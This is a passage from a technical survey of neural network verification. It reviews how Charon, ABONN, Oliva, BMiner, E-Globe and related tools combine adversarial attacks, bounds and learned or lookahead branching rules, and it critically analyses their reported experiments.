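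ReluVal found no counterexamples, although Wang and colleagues had reported that on ACAS Xu it produced 50% more adversarial examples on average than a leading gradient attack. Anderson and colleagues describe ReluVal as having no counterexample search, but it does test midpoints. With five inputs, repeated halving soon spreads these midpoints across the region, but with 84 free pixels, each cut shifts the midpoint along only one of them, by a quarter of that pixel's range. Reaching a counterexample that needs most of the pixels close to 1 therefore takes dozens of cuts, whereas PGD can move all the pixels in one step.

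Part of Charon's lead over AI2 comes from refutations, which AI2 cannot produce. The published ratios limit how large the lead can be for proofs alone. If Charon solved all 602 instances, AI2 with 64 zonotopes solved 602/1.597, or about 377. Subtracting the 123 refuted instances leaves Charon with 479 proofs, 27% more than AI2. If Charon solved fewer than 602, the 123 were a larger share of its total and its lead in proofs was smaller. The same calculation gives at most 47% more proofs than AI2 with one zonotope, and about 2.1 times as many as ReluVal.

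These lower figures better show what Charon adds to a verifier that already has a good attack. Anderson and colleagues do not report how many of the 123 counterexamples PGD found on its first run, before any cut. If it found nearly all of them, running PGD once beforehand would have given ReluVal or AI2 the same benefit. If it found many only after cuts, alternating attacks with splitting was itself useful, as in the XOR run, where two cuts moved the attack's starting point.

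### Search, learning and abstraction together

Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of the learned policy by comparing Charon with ReluVal on the properties that hold, where finding counterexamples gives no advantage. ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% of the instances that Charon solved. They attribute the difference to learning, because ReluVal's splitting rules are hand-written.

However, the two tools also use different abstract domains, and that difference alone can change the number of cuts. On the XOR region, ReluVal needs seven cuts, while Charon's policy can choose to keep two zonotopes, which proves the property with no cuts. The experiment doesn't show whether a verifier with Charon's domains and ReluVal's splitting rule would have done as well as Charon or much worse.

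Anderson and colleagues say they did not rebuild ReluVal's strategy inside Charon because their library lacked symbolic intervals. This is a good reason not to reproduce the whole tool, but the splitting rule does not depend on symbolic intervals. Charon already computes ReluVal's measure of influence, and setting the weights for the cut's position to zero makes every cut a bisection. A version of Charon that always halved the most influential side, with one fixed domain, would have tested the policy directly. They could also have compared it with random weights, a baseline Oh and colleagues had used when they tuned their analyser for C programs.

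The comparison with AI2 controls for more, since both tools use the same library and treat ReLUs the same way. Without the refuted instances, the lead is at most 27% or 47%, and it must come from splitting and from choosing the domain separately for each box. Some of this lead would probably remain under any reasonable splitting rule, because smaller boxes give tighter bounds.

On instances that both tools prove, Charon was 1.12 times faster than AI2 with one zonotope, even though AI2 performs a single analysis while Charon runs an attack and at least one analysis. The most likely explanation is that Charon's policy often chose intervals where they were precise enough. A fixed rule that always tried intervals first might have saved the same time, so this result does not show that the choice of domain had to be learned.

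The attack's second role, guiding the policy, also remains untested. Anderson and colleagues could have kept PGD for finding counterexamples but given the policy the centre of each box instead of x*. Any loss of performance would have measured how much the information from a failed attack helps. They ran neither this version nor one with the attack switched off.

The experiments provide some evidence of transfer, since the policy learned from ACAS Xu also worked on image classifiers. The regions differed too. A brightening property fixes some pixels, so its region has sides of length zero. These lower the average side length, which is one of the policy's four features. How much the training helped is unknown without results for an untrained policy on the same instances.

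### The figures as history

AI2, ReluVal and Reluplex were leading tools when Anderson and colleagues ran the experiments. Singh and colleagues published a newer method, DeepZ, in 2018, probably too late for inclusion. Its ReLU rule could have improved both AI2 and Charon, so using it might have widened or narrowed Charon's lead.

The networks were also small. If the last layer of each fully connected network is its output, the largest had 1,600 ReLUs, far fewer than the largest network in DeepZ's tests. Newer solvers have replaced ReluVal and Reluplex as the standard for comparison. No later paper appears to have run Charon on the same instances as these solvers, so the 2019 ratios cannot be used to rank Charon against them.

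## Experiments with attacks inside later verifiers

Charon's attack found 123 counterexamples in the 2019 experiments, but Anderson and colleagues did not measure whether it also helped Charon prove properties that hold. Later verifiers have used attacks to end the search early, order subproblems, refine an abstraction and supply upper bounds.

A successful attack settles the instance at once by showing that the property is false. If the property is true, no counterexample exists, and a good upper bound from the attack does not shrink the search. In ordinary minimisation, branch and bound discards any part of the search space whose lower bound exceeds the best value found so far, so a lower value removes more parts. A verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so it discards a part as soon as its lower bound is positive. If the best margin found so far is 0.2, the verifier has already discarded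 every part with a lower bound above 0.2. An attack can therefore speed up a proof only by changing what the verifier does next, such as which ReLU it splits, a choice that some verifiers learn from data. Even then, the attack helps only if it saves more time than it takes.

*E-Globe* reports timings that give a rough idea of how much time these attacks add. PGD averaged 0.002 seconds per image on a classifier of colour photographs with two hidden layers of 256 units. On a smaller digit classifier, a CROWN bound took about as long, and an α-CROWN bound took about 0.1 seconds. If these timings held on a single network, attacking every part would roughly double the running time of a verifier that uses CROWN but add only about 2% to one that uses α-CROWN.

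### Ending the search early

The simplest arrangement, used in SuperSimple, is to run a single attack before attempting the proof. The attack adds a fixed amount of time to each instance, which hardly matters if the proof takes minutes.

VeriNet, which Henriksen and Lomuscio presented in 2020, also runs attacks during the search. When a relaxation fails to prove a subproblem, its solution is an input at which the over-approximation allows a violation, and VeriNet starts a gradient search from that input.

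This can be a good place to start, as the XOR network shows on [0.3, 0.9]², where PGD got stuck at (0.3, 0.3) and missed the counterexample. Let z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which runs from −0.4 to 0.8. The upper line for h₂ is then (2/3)z + 4/15, and back-substitution gives

F ≥ −1/15 − (2/3)z

This bound is lowest at z = 0.8, which is the corner (0.9, 0.9). The network's real margin there is −0.6, so the search begins at a counterexample and needs no gradient step.

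Many verifiers only evaluate the network at the relaxed solution, which takes one forward pass, and don't search further. If the real margin there is positive, the point is a spurious counterexample: it violates the property only in the over-approximation. When the property is true, every counterexample from the relaxation is spurious, so a verifier that uses these points only to stop early gains nothing from them.

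### Ordering the subproblems

A verifier that stops at the first counterexample can save time by first checking the subproblems most likely to contain one. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) shows that a robustness property can be split into one subproblem for each incorrect class the network might choose. Guo and colleagues used this division in eager falsification (2021). According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), the method measures the similarity between classes, called affinity, and begins with the incorrect classes most likely to yield a counterexample.

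With ten classes, the correct class has nine rivals, and the verifier checks each one as a separate problem. Suppose only one rival can outscore the correct class and each problem takes the same time. The verifier reaches that rival on the fifth problem on average if the order is random, and on the first if the order is perfect. If the property is true, the verifier has to rule out all nine rivals, whatever the order.

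The same reasoning applies to the parts that branch and bound creates. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, presented ABONN, which splits on ReLUs and scores each undecided part by

λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min

Here depth is the number of splits that led to the part, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the lower bound on the part's margin, and p_min is the lowest such bound. A part scores higher if its bound is more negative or if it lies deeper in the tree, where the approximation is tighter and a negative bound is more likely to reflect a real violation. ABONN sets λ to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally, but in a network with 6,756 ReLUs, forty splits add only 0.003 to the score, so the bound determines almost every comparison.

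ABONN uses these scores in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the child with the larger value of

R + c · √(2 ln T / t)

where R is the best score found below that child, T is the number of nodes in the parent's subtree, t is the number in the child's, and c is 0.2. The second term favours neglected branches. If two children have subtrees of 15 and 5 nodes and their parent's has 21, the terms are 0.13 and 0.22. ABONN therefore picks the less explored child unless its score is lower by more than about 0.09.

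Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Their baseline computed the same bounds and used the same rule for choosing ReLUs, but examined the parts breadth-first, so the comparison isolates the effect of the search order. On three convolutional networks for CIFAR photographs, ABONN solved 248 of 336 instances and the baseline solved 76. On two fully connected digit classifiers, ABONN solved 149 of 216 and the baseline solved 154.

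They also compared running times separately on violated and true properties for two of the networks. On the smaller digit classifier, ABONN was faster than the baseline on violated properties, and the two took almost the same time on true ones. On the deepest CIFAR network, ABONN was faster on both kinds of property. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that ABONN's search order led to better choices of which ReLUs to split.

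This explanation is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, in which the choice of ReLU depends only on the splits already made on the same branch. The finished proof therefore needs the same parts whatever order they are handled in. The speedup on true properties might come from a feature of the program that the printed algorithm omits, and it needs a separate test before it can count as evidence that ordering helps proofs.

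Zhang and colleagues, a team that largely overlaps with ABONN's, followed it with Oliva, which uses a similar score in two ways. The greedy version always moves to the child that the score rates as more likely to contain a counterexample. The other version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes fewer random choices as it proceeds. On 690 instances, again with 1,000 seconds each, the greedy version solved 539, the annealing version 510 and a breadth-first baseline 276.

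On two of the CIFAR networks, Oliva was typically 2.5 to 3 times faster than the baseline on violated properties. On true properties it was about as fast as the baseline, which matches the reasoning above. Over all instances, the greedy version had a median speedup of 2.2 and a maximum of 81, but in the worst case it took 50 times as long as the baseline.

Randomness can help when the score is misleading. On one violated instance, ABONN found no counterexample even when Zhang and colleagues let it run past the time limit, but repeated runs of the annealing version found one.

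The way Zhang and colleagues selected the instances may exaggerate these gains. For each image, they adjusted the permitted change until the baseline could not settle the instance without splitting. The procedure used no gradient attack, so PGD might have refuted some of the instances immediately. NeuralSAT, a competing verifier that began with a random attack, failed to solve 226 instances that greedy Oliva solved. This suggests that many of those instances were not trivial, although a random attack is usually weaker than PGD.

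### Failed proofs as a guide for attacks

ABONN and Oliva use the bounds from failed proofs to decide where to look for counterexamples, whereas Charon uses the result of a failed attack to plan the proof. On each part they examine, ABONN and Oliva only check whether the relaxed solution is a real counterexample, and do not run PGD.

In 2022, Zhang, Wang and other developers of β-CROWN presented BaB-Attack, which applies the same idea to a pure attack. It uses branch and bound over the active and inactive states of ReLUs to search for regions where a counterexample is likely. Fixing the state of a ReLU can free a stuck search, as the cuts did in Charon's run on the XOR network. BaB-Attack looks only for counterexamples, so it can help only when the property is false.

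A method for speeding up proofs uses the bounds differently. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, start from the observation that the lower bound usually rises with every split along a branch until it becomes positive. Instead of computing a new bound after each split, their verifier, BMiner, estimates where the bound will cross zero and jumps there. If the bound was p₀ at the root and is p after t splits, the estimate is

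t · p₀ / (p₀ − p)

For example, if the bound rises from −2 to −1.2 in four splits, BMiner next tries ten splits at once. If the bound is then positive, BMiner searches between four and ten for the smallest number of splits at which the proof succeeds. If that number is nine, nine branches remain to be examined, one for each split taken the other way.

In the version that Ren and colleagues call gradient-based, the gradient is the slope of the verifier's bound along a branch. BMiner never follows the gradient of the network. On five networks, it took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN. In the worst case, where the estimate overshot, it took 17% more time.

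They also report proofs and refutations separately for 500 instances, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The table compares these results with the totals from the Oliva experiments, which used 690 instances and the same five network architectures.

| Verifier | Solved out of 690 | Proved out of 500 | Refuted out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 307 | 364 | 7 |
| Oliva | 539 (greedy version) | 284 | 44 |
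| BMiner, gradient-based | not tested | 373 | 12 |

Oliva solved far more of the 690 instances than α,β-CROWN, but fewer of the 500 (328 against 371). The two teams share three members, so rivalry between groups is unlikely to explain the difference. The mix of true and false properties probably matters more. On the 500 instances, which include many true properties, Oliva refuted at least 37 properties that α,β-CROWN did not, but proved 80 fewer. A verifier that orders its work to find counterexamples can therefore solve more or fewer instances than another verifier, depending on how many of the properties are false.

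Oliva and α,β-CROWN compute their bounds with different methods, so the table does not isolate the effect of the order. The breadth-first comparisons are better evidence of that effect.

### Steering the refinement of an abstraction

When a property holds, a spurious counterexample can be useful if it shows where the over-approximation is too loose. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method from software verification, is built on this idea. Anderson and colleagues credit Pulina and Tacchella with the earliest use of abstraction and refinement on neural networks.

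*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a version that merges neurons to build a smaller network whose margin is never higher than the original's, so if the property holds for the small network, it also holds for the original. If the verifier finds a violation in the small network, it evaluates the original at the same input. If the original also violates the property there, the property is false. Otherwise the point is spurious, and the verifier uses it to decide which merged neurons to separate.

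Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden units a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the margin 1.5 − a − b. The true minimum is 0.5, since a + b = |x₁ − x₂| never exceeds 1. Replacing both units with c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is at least as large as either of them, gives a smaller network with the margin 1.5 − 2c, which falls to −2.5 at (1, 1). The original margin at that point is 1.5, so the counterexample is spurious and the verifier has to separate a from b again.

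PGD can find the violation at (1, 1) in a few steps, so adding an attack to this loop spares the verifier from needing an exact solver to find that the small network violates the property. The original property is true, but the skipped solver call could not have proved it, because the small network does violate the property. CLEVEREST (Zhao et al., 2022) uses adversarial attacks inside a CEGAR loop to speed it up in this way. The gain depends on how often the small networks have violations that an attack can find, and every further attack fails once the abstraction is precise enough for the proof.

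The refinement loop can be useful without an attack. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) reports that a CEGAR method made the exact solvers Marabou and Planet considerably faster, especially on difficult problems. A fair test of CLEVEREST's idea therefore has to compare the loop with attacks to the same loop without them, rather than to a solver that uses no refinement.

Spurious-region refinement, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, works with a set of possible violations instead of one point. It assumes a counterexample exists, tightens the neurons' bounds under that assumption, and repeats the analysis with the new bounds. If no values remain, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

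The XOR network on [0.3, 0.7]² shows the principle with intervals alone. The margin is 1 + 2z − 4h₂, where z lies between −0.4 and 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.4. A counterexample needs a margin of zero or less, so z can be at most (4 · 0.4 − 1)/2 = 0.3. h₂ is then also at most 0.3, which limits z to 0.1. Repeating the step limits z to −0.3, where h₂ is zero, and then to −0.5. Since z is at least −0.4, no counterexample exists. This proves the property without splitting the region, where plain intervals gave a lower bound of −1.4 on the margin.

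Yang and colleagues' method uses linear programming and the tighter DeepPoly bounds, but the reasoning is the same. The method helps with true properties because it uses every violation that the over-approximation still allows. An attack supplies only one input at a time, and finding that one input satisfies the property does not rule out violations at other inputs.

### Upper bounds on the distance to a counterexample

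An attack can directly shorten a proof when the goal is to find the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. In *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues built Agrify, which finds this change with integer programming. Agrify first runs PGD to find an adversarial example, at a distance ε̂ from the original input. The nearest adversarial example cannot be farther away, so the solver only has to search within ε̂.

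A smaller region has fewer ambiguous ReLUs, each of which adds a yes-or-no variable to the integer program. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the original input is (−2, 0, 3) and three hidden units receive x − 2y − z, −2x + 2y + z and x + z. PGD finds an adversarial example at distance 1. Within that distance, only the third unit is ambiguous, because its input ranges from −1 to 3. If the solver had to allow changes of up to 2, all three units would be ambiguous, giving eight combinations of states instead of two.

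Zhu and colleagues report speedups of up to 69 times over three other complete verifiers, with the greatest improvement on networks trained against attacks. By default, their program checks only the rival class with the second-highest score on the original input, so a result of "robust" does not rule out misclassification as any of the other eight.

The benefit does not apply to a property with a fixed ε. If PGD finds a counterexample within ε, the property is false and no proof is needed. If the nearest one it finds is farther away, the attack does not shrink the region to verify, which already ends at ε.

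### E-Globe's search from both sides

For a fixed region, *E-Globe* combines lower bounds from β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN that takes account of ReLU splits, with upper bounds from a local optimiser. The optimiser does not follow the network's gradient as PGD does. It represents each ambiguous ReLU, with input z and output h, by two extra variables:

z = p − q, h = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p · q = 0

The last condition forces p or q to be zero, so these constraints describe the ReLU exactly. For h₂ in the XOR network at (0.3, 0.3), z is −0.4, which gives p = 0 and q = 0.4. The optimiser changes the inputs and these variables together to lower the margin. Like PGD, it can stop at a local minimum, but its result also includes an activation pattern, the set of ReLUs active at that point.

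The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the whole region with α-CROWN. If it is positive, the property is proved.
2. Run the optimiser on the whole region. If it finds a negative margin, return the input as a counterexample.
3. Take the part with the lowest bound and choose an ambiguous ReLU to split. The choice combines the expected improvement in the bound with a bonus for agreeing with the activation pattern from the optimiser.
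4. Compute a β-CROWN bound on each half. Discard a half if its bound is positive and keep it otherwise.
5. After a set number of bounds, run the optimiser again on the current part, starting from its previous solution.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the search finds a counterexample, proves every part, or brings the two bounds within a chosen tolerance of each other.

The printed algorithm takes the highest of the parts' lower bounds as the overall lower bound. This must be a mistake, because the sound choice is the lowest. If two parts have bounds of −0.5 and 0.3, the algorithm as printed would return 0.3 and report the property as proved, although the first part could still contain a counterexample.

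The tolerance makes *E-Globe* incomplete. With a tolerance of 1, for instance, it may stop with a lower bound of −0.5 and an upper bound of 0.4, which leaves the sign of the minimum unknown. The reported speedups of two to three orders of magnitude over integer programming grow as the tolerance increases.

The optimiser's upper bounds were much tighter than PGD's. On the first 100 CIFAR images, with changes of up to 0.01, the average distance from the true minimum was 0.0005 for the optimiser and 0.17 for PGD. With changes of up to 0.03, the distances were 0.003 and 0.204. *E-Globe* reports a bound from its optimiser on every image, but from PGD on only 21% of images at 0.01 and 42% at 0.03, because it counts PGD as having a bound only when it finds a counterexample. This understates PGD's coverage, since the margin at any point PGD visits is a valid upper bound.

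The optimiser also ran for much longer than PGD. It averaged 0.4 to 1.4 seconds on the small digit classifier and took up to about 30 seconds on many of the CIFAR images, while PGD took 0.002 seconds. PGD could restart about 500 times in one second. The experiment shows that the optimiser gives better bounds than a brief attack, but not that it would still do so if PGD had the same amount of time.

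On the one difficult instance that *E-Globe* follows in detail, the optimiser's upper bound came close to the true minimum in the early rounds, and almost all later progress in closing the gap came from rising lower bounds. After those early rounds, the optimiser could contribute to a proof only through its activation pattern.

*E-Globe* tests this contribution on the same instance by removing the bonus for agreeing with the pattern. The lower bound rose faster with the bonus, and the difference became pronounced after about 200 rounds of splitting. This is direct evidence that the result of a counterexample search can make the lower bound needed for a proof tighten faster. But the test covers a single instance on a network with two hidden layers, and it counts rounds, which leave out the time spent running the optimiser. It does not show how many more true properties the verifier could prove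 within a fixed time.

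## Experiments with learned choices of split and abstraction

In *E-Globe*, the optimiser's activation pattern sped up a proof by changing which ReLU the verifier split next. Charon's learned policy chooses both what to split and which abstract domain to use, and Anderson and colleagues did not test the two choices separately. Later researchers mostly study one choice at a time, such as which ReLU to split, which settings to use, or when to give up on an instance. Many also compare rules within a single verifier, so that any difference in speed comes from the rule.

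### Why a bad choice cannot produce a false proof

As with Charon's policy, a rule that chooses ReLUs badly can waste time but cannot cause a false proof, because the active and inactive cases together cover the whole problem and the verifier must still prove each one soundly. A learned rule could cause a false proof if it were allowed to discard a case merely because it predicted that the case contains no counterexample.

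A search that splits on ReLUs always ends, even if it chooses them badly, whereas bad cuts of the input region could make Charon run forever. Each split fixes one more ReLU, so a branch with n ambiguous ReLUs ends after at most n splits. But 40 ambiguous ReLUs allow about a trillion combinations, so under a time limit a bad rule can leave a provable property undecided.

### Scores computed without training

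The most direct way to judge a split is to try it. Strong branching does this for every candidate, computes a lower bound on both resulting parts, and keeps the candidate that improves the bounds most. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar measure the improvement by

m = (min(l₁, 0) + min(l₂, 0) − 2l) / (−2l)

where l is the negative lower bound before the split and l₁ and l₂ are the bounds on the two parts. The formula counts a positive bound as zero, because any positive bound is enough for a proof. If the split proves both parts, m is 1, and if it improves neither bound, m is 0.

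A small network from *Learning to Split* shows the calculation. It has inputs x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], hidden units n₁ = ReLU(2x₁) and n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and output y = n₂ − n₁. If the claim is y > −0.5, the margin is y + 0.5. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin over the whole region.

If the verifier splits n₁, the inactive case has x₁ ≤ 0, which forces n₂ to zero as well. The margin is then 0.5, which proves this part. The bound on the active case stays at −1.5, so

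m = (0 − 1.5 + 3) / 3 = 0.5

If it splits n₂ instead, both parts keep a bound of −1.5, because both contain the point (1, 1), where the margin really is −1.5. This gives m = 0, so strong branching picks n₁. (The paper says that neither case of n₂ determines the state of n₁. In fact, if n₂ is active, then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so n₁ is active too.)

On a real network, these trial splits take too long. In Lu and Kumar's main experiments, a part typically had 1,300 ambiguous ReLUs, and testing about 140 of them took roughly 200 seconds. At that rate, testing all of them would take about half an hour for a single split.

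Verifiers therefore use scores that approximate strong branching. BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues introduced, uses the bounds on each ReLU and the biases of the preceding layers to estimate the improvement without carrying out the split. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR's estimates to shortlist splits, then tries each one and computes real bounds. FSB is the standard rule in α,β-CROWN.

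*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends such estimates to activation functions other than ReLU. Its score reuses linear bounds saved from the initial analysis, so the verifier does not have to propagate new bounds through the whole network for every candidate. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses spurious counterexamples and prioritizes the neurons responsible for them.

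Other scores use gradients. ReluVal's influence measure uses them to rank inputs, and its successor Neurify uses them to rank ReLUs. When Lu and Kumar ran Neurify on 200 properties of a digit classifier with a two-minute limit, it timed out on 183 of them. But they had chosen the 200 properties that BaBSR solved fastest, and they compared whole programs, so the result is weak evidence about the gradient scores themselves.

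### A graph network that imitates strong branching

Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network (GNN), which takes a graph as input, to predict the ReLU that strong branching would choose. The graph represents the classifier being verified, with a node for each input, hidden unit and output, and the classifier's weights on the edges.

Each hidden unit has a short list of features, including its bias, the bounds l and u on its input, and −lu/(u − l), which measures how loose its triangle relaxation is. The list also includes values from the linear program that produced the current lower bound.

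The GNN then computes 64 numbers for every node. A forward pass goes through the layers in order and combines each node's features with a weighted sum of the numbers from the preceding layer. This pass carries information about how loose the bounds have become at each unit. A backward pass does the same from the output towards the input, and carries information about how much that looseness affects the margin. After two rounds, a small scoring network converts each unit's 64 numbers into a score, and the verifier splits the ambiguous ReLU with the highest score. All units of the same kind share the same update functions, so the GNN can also process classifiers with more units or layers than those in its training data.

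For training, Lu and Kumar ran strong branching at 17,958 points in searches on 430 properties. They grouped the candidates at each point into ten classes by their value of m. The training loss penalises the GNN whenever a candidate from a higher class does not outscore one from a lower class by at least 1. For example, if the higher-class candidate scores 2.0 and the lower-class one scores 1.4, the penalty is 0.4.

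After a poor split, the two new parts have almost the same features as the part that was split, so the GNN is likely to choose badly again. The verifier therefore also tries BaBSR's choice whenever the GNN's gives m below 0.2, and keeps the better of the two. On the smallest photograph classifier, the verifier used the GNN's choice 93% of the time on average, but on one property it used BaBSR's 65% of the time.

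The experiments used CIFAR image classifiers. The verifier always computed bounds the same way, and only the splitting rule changed. The GNN was trained on the base network, which has 3,172 ReLUs. The wide network has 6,244 ReLUs and the deep network has 6,756.

| Test set | Splitting steps, BaBSR | Splitting steps, GNN | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 579 | 286 | 545 | 273 |
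| Base, medium | 1,405 | 583 | 1,370 | 592 |
| Base, hard | 2,494 | 995 | 3,128 | 1,577 |
| Wide | 843 | 387 | 4,137 | 2,368 |
| Deep | 417 | 209 | 4,016 | 2,309 |

The GNN roughly halved the number of branches (listed in the table as splitting steps) and the running time, including on the two larger networks. Lu and Kumar selected only properties that BaBSR had proved or left undecided, so the savings come from faster proofs, not from finding counterexamples early.

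This selection also affects the comparison. BaBSR's running time determined whether a property counted as easy, medium or hard, so the harder groups probably include some properties on which BaBSR happened to choose splits badly and another rule could easily do better. On the other hand, BaBSR had solved every property in the wide and deep sets within the two-hour limit, while the GNN timed out on about 38 of 300 and 12 of 250. The branch counts exclude timeouts, which were the GNN's worst failures.

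The running times also leave out training. If every training and validation sample took 200 seconds on one processor core, producing them took about 55 days of processor time. Training itself added less than seven hours. Over all 2,216 test properties in the table, the GNN saved about 27 days compared with BaBSR. At this rate, it would have to verify about 4,500 such properties to save as much time as it took to produce its training data.

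The GNN trained on CIFAR photographs did not transfer to handwritten digits. Lu and Kumar tried it on 20 properties of an MNIST classifier, and BaBSR was better on all 20. A new GNN trained on MNIST beat BaBSR, taking 623 seconds on average instead of 878 on the smallest network. But an integer-programming solver, which needed no training, took 411 seconds.

The GNN's advantage also depends on how long each bound takes to compute. On the base network, the GNN took 0.02 seconds to choose a split and each linear program took about 1.1 seconds, so choosing added little to the running time. A CROWN bound can take only a few milliseconds on a small network. With bounds that fast, choosing a split could take longer than bounding the resulting parts, and halving the number of branches might no longer halve the running time.

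### Reinforcement learning in Marabou

Strong branching measures only the immediate effect of a split, but a split that barely improves the bound may make later ones much more effective. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz choose splits with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the long-term results of its own choices. They built the learned rule into the exact solver Marabou.

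The state describes the current part of the search. For each ReLU, it includes the bounds, whether the unit is already fixed, and several hand-written scores such as BaBSR's. It also includes the depth, the number of splits so far and the number of ReLUs still unfixed. An action chooses which ReLU to split and which of its two cases to examine first.

The reward is a penalty that depends on how much work follows the split. If k ReLUs are unfixed before the split, a complete search below it could need 2^k − 1 splits. Once the search below it ends, the rule receives

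reward = −(splits actually made) / (2^k − 1)

With k = 5, for example, a search that ends after 3 splits receives −3/31, or about −0.1, and one that needs all 31 receives −1.

Swisa and Katz chose this ratio to make penalties comparable at different depths, but it gives very little information early in the search. With 50 unfixed ReLUs, even a million splits produce a penalty of only about one billionth, which hardly distinguishes good choices from bad ones. The ACAS Xu networks in their experiments have 300 ReLUs each. However, the learned rule did not depend on the penalty alone, because it first learned to imitate existing rules, and in the tests a hand-written rule made the first three splits on every branch.

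The experiments used two separately trained rules, one for the ACAS Xu safety properties and one for robustness properties of a single ACAS Xu network. Training each rule took about two hours and consisted of 5,000 steps with demonstrations from the existing rules, followed by 40,000 steps in which the learned rule also explored on its own. Each instance had a one-hour time limit, and the averages count a timeout as one hour.

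| Rule in Marabou | Safety, solved of 170 | Safety, average seconds | Robustness, solved of 2,970 | Robustness, average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

Polarity prefers ReLUs whose bounds are balanced around zero, and Pseudo-Impact tracks how much earlier splits on each ReLU have helped. The learned rule solved the most instances in both experiments, but only two more than BaBSR on the safety properties. Swisa and Katz report iterations of the solver's main loop instead of splits. The learned rule needed more iterations than Polarity in both experiments, although its running time was lower.

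The averages do not include the two hours spent training the rule. Compared with Polarity, the rule saved more than that in each test, about 3.7 hours in total on the safety properties and 17 hours on the robustness properties. Training the rule took far less time than training the GNN because it did not need strong branching to label thousands of examples.

The robustness result may be flawed. Swisa and Katz say they trained on about 5% of the queries and tested on the rest. That would leave about 2,850 of the 3,000 robustness queries for testing, but the results cover 2,970. Either the training set was smaller than they say, or the results include some training queries. They leave testing the rule on a different architecture to future work.

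### Looking two splits ahead

A verifier can also examine the later effects of a split without learning to predict them. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, propose the following procedure:

1. Use a quick score to select a shortlist of ambiguous ReLUs.
2. For each one, simulate the split and compute new bounds in both parts.
3. In each part, let the usual rule choose another ReLU, and simulate that split as well.
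4. Combine the results into one score, restore the original state and split the ReLU with the best score.

Simulating splits takes time, so Davis and colleagues use lookahead only for the first few levels of the search and then return to the usual rule. They describe FSB as a version of lookahead that simulates one split instead of two and runs throughout the search.

In Marabou, the score counts how many other ReLUs become fixed. If a split fixes a ReLUs in one part and b in the other, its score is

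ab / (a + b + 1)

A split that fixes 9 ReLUs in one part and 1 in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while a split that fixes 5 in each scores 25/11, or about 2.3. Both fix ten ReLUs in total, but the verifier must finish both parts, and the harder part takes most of the work. If the fixed ReLUs are among 20 ambiguous ones, the uneven split leaves 2^11 + 2^19 = 526,336 possible combinations of ReLU states, and the even split leaves 2 · 2^15 = 65,536.

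For two levels of splits, lookahead first applies the formula to each pair of counts at the bottom level, then to the two results. Suppose a candidate leads to counts of 6 and 6 in one part, and 2 and 2 in the other. The formula gives 2.77 and 0.8, which combine to 0.48. A candidate with counts of 4 and 4 in both parts gets 1.78 for each part, which combine to 0.69, so lookahead ranks this candidate higher.

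Counting fixed ReLUs can miss a split's effect on the margin. In the network with hidden units n₁ and n₂, splitting either unit fixes the other in exactly one part, so both splits score 0. Strong branching selects n₁ because the verifier can immediately prove one of the resulting parts. In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues use a score based on bounds instead of counts.

The simulated splits can also tighten the original problem. If a unit's input is at least 0.1 in one part and at least 0.4 in the other, it is at least 0.1 everywhere, so the unit is always active. Davis and colleagues use this tightening in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they consider it unsound because bounds can become looser after a split. Looser bounds might make the step less useful, but it would still be sound, because a unit that valid bounds show to be active in both parts is active in the whole region.

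Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou on 2,355 instances, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Adding it to BaBSR raised the number solved from 1,192 to 1,228, and adding it to Pseudo-Impact raised it from 1,174 to 1,201. The 57% gain that the paper highlights comes from one benchmark, NAP, on which BaBSR solved 30 instances alone and 47 with lookahead.

The gain on NAP also depends strongly on one setting, which the paper calls lookahead depth. Lookahead solved 47 instances at depth 5, but only 36 at depth 4, 6 or 8, and 45 at depth 10. If better splits alone explained the improvement, the number of solved instances would probably vary more smoothly with depth. The improvement may therefore be smaller on other instances of the same kind.

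In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved about as many instances as FSB (619 and 617), but it was faster. Davis and colleagues separately examined true properties that needed branch and bound. On the four networks where both rules solved the same number of these, lookahead reduced the average time by 16% to 22%. They report running times but not the number of splits, so it is unclear how much smaller the searches became.

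Lookahead takes time on every instance, including easy ones. On one easy NAP instance, it raised Marabou's time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a difficult instance from another benchmark, it reduced the time from 538 to 66 seconds, including 7 seconds for the simulated splits. Lookahead needs no training, so these times include all of its computation.

### What learning adds to a computed score

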